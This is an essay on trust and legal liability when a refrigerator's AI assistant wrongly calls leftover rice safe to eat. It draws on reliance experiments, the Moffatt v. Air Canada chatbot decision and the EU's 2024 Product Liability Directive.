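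In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

This suggests that if a refrigerator's assistant supported "it's safe" with a fluent paragraph about storage temperatures, users would be more likely to believe it, even though there would be no more evidence for it. The closest thing to a source that the assistant could give would be its temperature reading with the time, such as "The air has been at 4 °C since 21:10. I have no record of the rice before then."

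Two papers from 2026 deal with fitting the signal to the individual answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* concerns whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence, and *When Should I Trust This?* concerns indicators that help people judge how factual a chatbot's answer is. Either approach could fail in the rice case if it measured only confidence, because a model can be confident based only on how people usually store rice.

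No participant in the experiments described here had to decide whether to eat something. The results are good evidence that wording affects reliance, but weaker evidence of how it would affect a hungry person who wants to be told that a bowl of rice is safe to eat.

### A warning on every answer

The notice "AI can make mistakes" cannot help anyone tell which replies are wrong. The same was true of the safety warnings that came with every AI answer about the Hangzhou fact-checkers' mushroom.

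Suppose that an assistant gives 100 replies about food and 10 are wrong. If every reply carries the same general notice, a user who sees it still faces a 10 per cent chance of error. If the assistant instead adds a specific statement when it lacks a relevant record, the statement might appear on 8 of the wrong replies and 9 of the right ones. Replies with the statement would then be wrong 47 per cent of the time (8 of 17), and replies without it 2.4 per cent of the time (2 of 83). These figures are invented, but any statement that appears on a larger share of wrong replies than of right ones will help users tell which replies are more likely to be wrong.

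A general notice can still help the first time users read it, if they had assumed that the device was never wrong. After that, they stop noticing it.

The statement "I cannot tell how long this was out of the refrigerator" also identifies the missing fact, which the user may know. An assistant could hardly add "so it's safe to eat" without obviously contradicting itself, and people in the 2025 experiment relied less on wrong answers that came with inconsistent explanations. But a language model may omit the statement when it matters. Ordinary software could add it whenever the answer depends on the hours before the container went into the refrigerator and the refrigerator has no record of them.

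Researchers could compare the two warnings by giving people the same wrong answer about leftovers with a general notice, the specific statement or neither, and recording who would eat the food. They should repeat the test with right answers to find out how much good food each warning would lead people to waste.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A warning, or a correct statement somewhere else, may not protect a company in court, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in Canada, shows.

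When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

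Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there. The link did not change this, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The award was 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

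The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a financial loss, not an injury. The chatbot's mistake was also about the airline's own rules, which Air Canada could have checked. A refrigerator maker has no way to find out how long a customer's rice stood on the stove, but it can prevent its product from implying that it has this information.

### What the EU's new directive covers

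Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. But a software update can count as a new product if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that let a 2025 refrigerator judge leftovers for the first time might meet that test.

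Under the directive, software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The directive also covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Examples in the recitals, the paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, include a service that monitors and regulates a smart refrigerator's temperature and a voice assistant that controls products. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects in software and related services within its control, even if the defects arise after the sale.

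Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a European traveller in Moffatt's position would need to rely on other law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

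### How the directive treats warnings and foreseeable use

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the injured person believed. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and the needs of its intended users. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, the court also considers whether the product failed to do so.

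The way a product is presented can help either the manufacturer or the injured person. A clear statement of what the camera cannot detect may lower the safety that people can reasonably expect, while a phrase such as "Always know what's fresh" may raise it. But according to the European Union's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person either, so a clause in the terms of use disclaiming all responsibility would have no effect on that person's claim.

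Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. A maker that puts a voice assistant in a refrigerator can easily foresee that people will ask whether the food inside is safe, even if the manual tells them not to. Calling that misuse would be even harder if the maker's advertising had suggested the question.

### Which countries have adopted it

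A directive needs national legislation, and an injured person generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. By August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished that legislation, twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly visible progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December, as Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria published a draft for comment, but by 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had not introduced a bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

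National laws will also differ on some points, such as whether they allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany's draft kept this defence and Finland's did not include it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026).

### A refrigerator that wrongly calls rice safe

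Suppose a company starts selling a refrigerator in Germany in January 2027 and advertises that its assistant can help people decide what is safe to eat. The set-up screen warns one user that AI can make mistakes. Her flatmate later leaves cooked rice on the stove overnight and puts it in the refrigerator at seven in the morning. At lunchtime, not knowing the rice was left out, she asks the assistant whether it is safe. The assistant replies, "Yes, it has been stored at 4 °C." She reheats the rice, eats it and ends up in hospital.

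As of 5 December 2026, the new rules do not yet apply, so no court has decided any of the points that follow.

The maker's best defence is that only the information was wrong, since the refrigerator kept the food cold and its thermometer was accurate. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in 2021, in *VI v Krone*. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

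The flatmate's best reply is that the maker's software produced the refrigerator's answer from the maker's sensor, rather than repeating text someone had written in advance. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". They also give the example of a smoke alarm, which can be defective because it stays silent in a fire, even though it fails only by giving wrong information. Live traffic data for a navigation system is also information, and the recitals list it as a related service.

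Her reply seems stronger, because the assistant based its answer on this refrigerator's thermometer. If she had asked how long cooked rice generally keeps and got a wrong figure, the case would look more like the newspaper's. Courts will have to decide at what point between these two examples an AI system's answers stop being mere information.

If the answer falls under the directive, the maker can argue that the public knows AI makes mistakes and cannot expect a refrigerator to replace a food laboratory. She can respond that she expected only that the assistant would not present a current air temperature as proof of how the rice had been kept earlier. The maker could have provided a safer answer at little cost and without a better sensor. The general notice gave her no more reason to doubt this reply than the correct one about the milk. A specific statement that the refrigerator had no record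 of the rice before seven would have given the maker a much better case and might have prevented the illness.

The defence for undiscoverable defects would probably not help the maker, who would have to prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Engineers already know that a thermometer does not record how warm food was before it arrived.

Her greatest difficulty may be proving that the rice made her ill and that she would not have eaten it if the assistant had declined to answer. The rice may be gone by the time a doctor asks about it. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the door records, the temperature log and the assistant's exact reply. If the maker fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

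The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The recitals give the inner workings of AI systems and the link between a food product and an illness as examples of such complexity. It remains unsettled how likely the defect or link must be.

A third party's mistake, such as the man's leaving the rice out, does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also caused the harm. But the injured user's own fault can reduce it, even to nothing. If she had seen the rice on the stove at midnight and asked the assistant anyway, a court might well reduce her compensation. It is less clear whether ignoring a warning on a set-up screen would count as fault.

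None of this gives a maker much reason to avoid needless refusals. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is unsafe, not if it is unfit for use, so declining every question about food would make a refrigerator's assistant useless but would not make the refrigerator defective. Few people would sue over a bowl of rice they threw away unnecessarily. Liability therefore gives makers a reason to stop their devices from wrongly calling food safe, but only demanding customers and good product tests will push makers to have their devices answer the questions they can.
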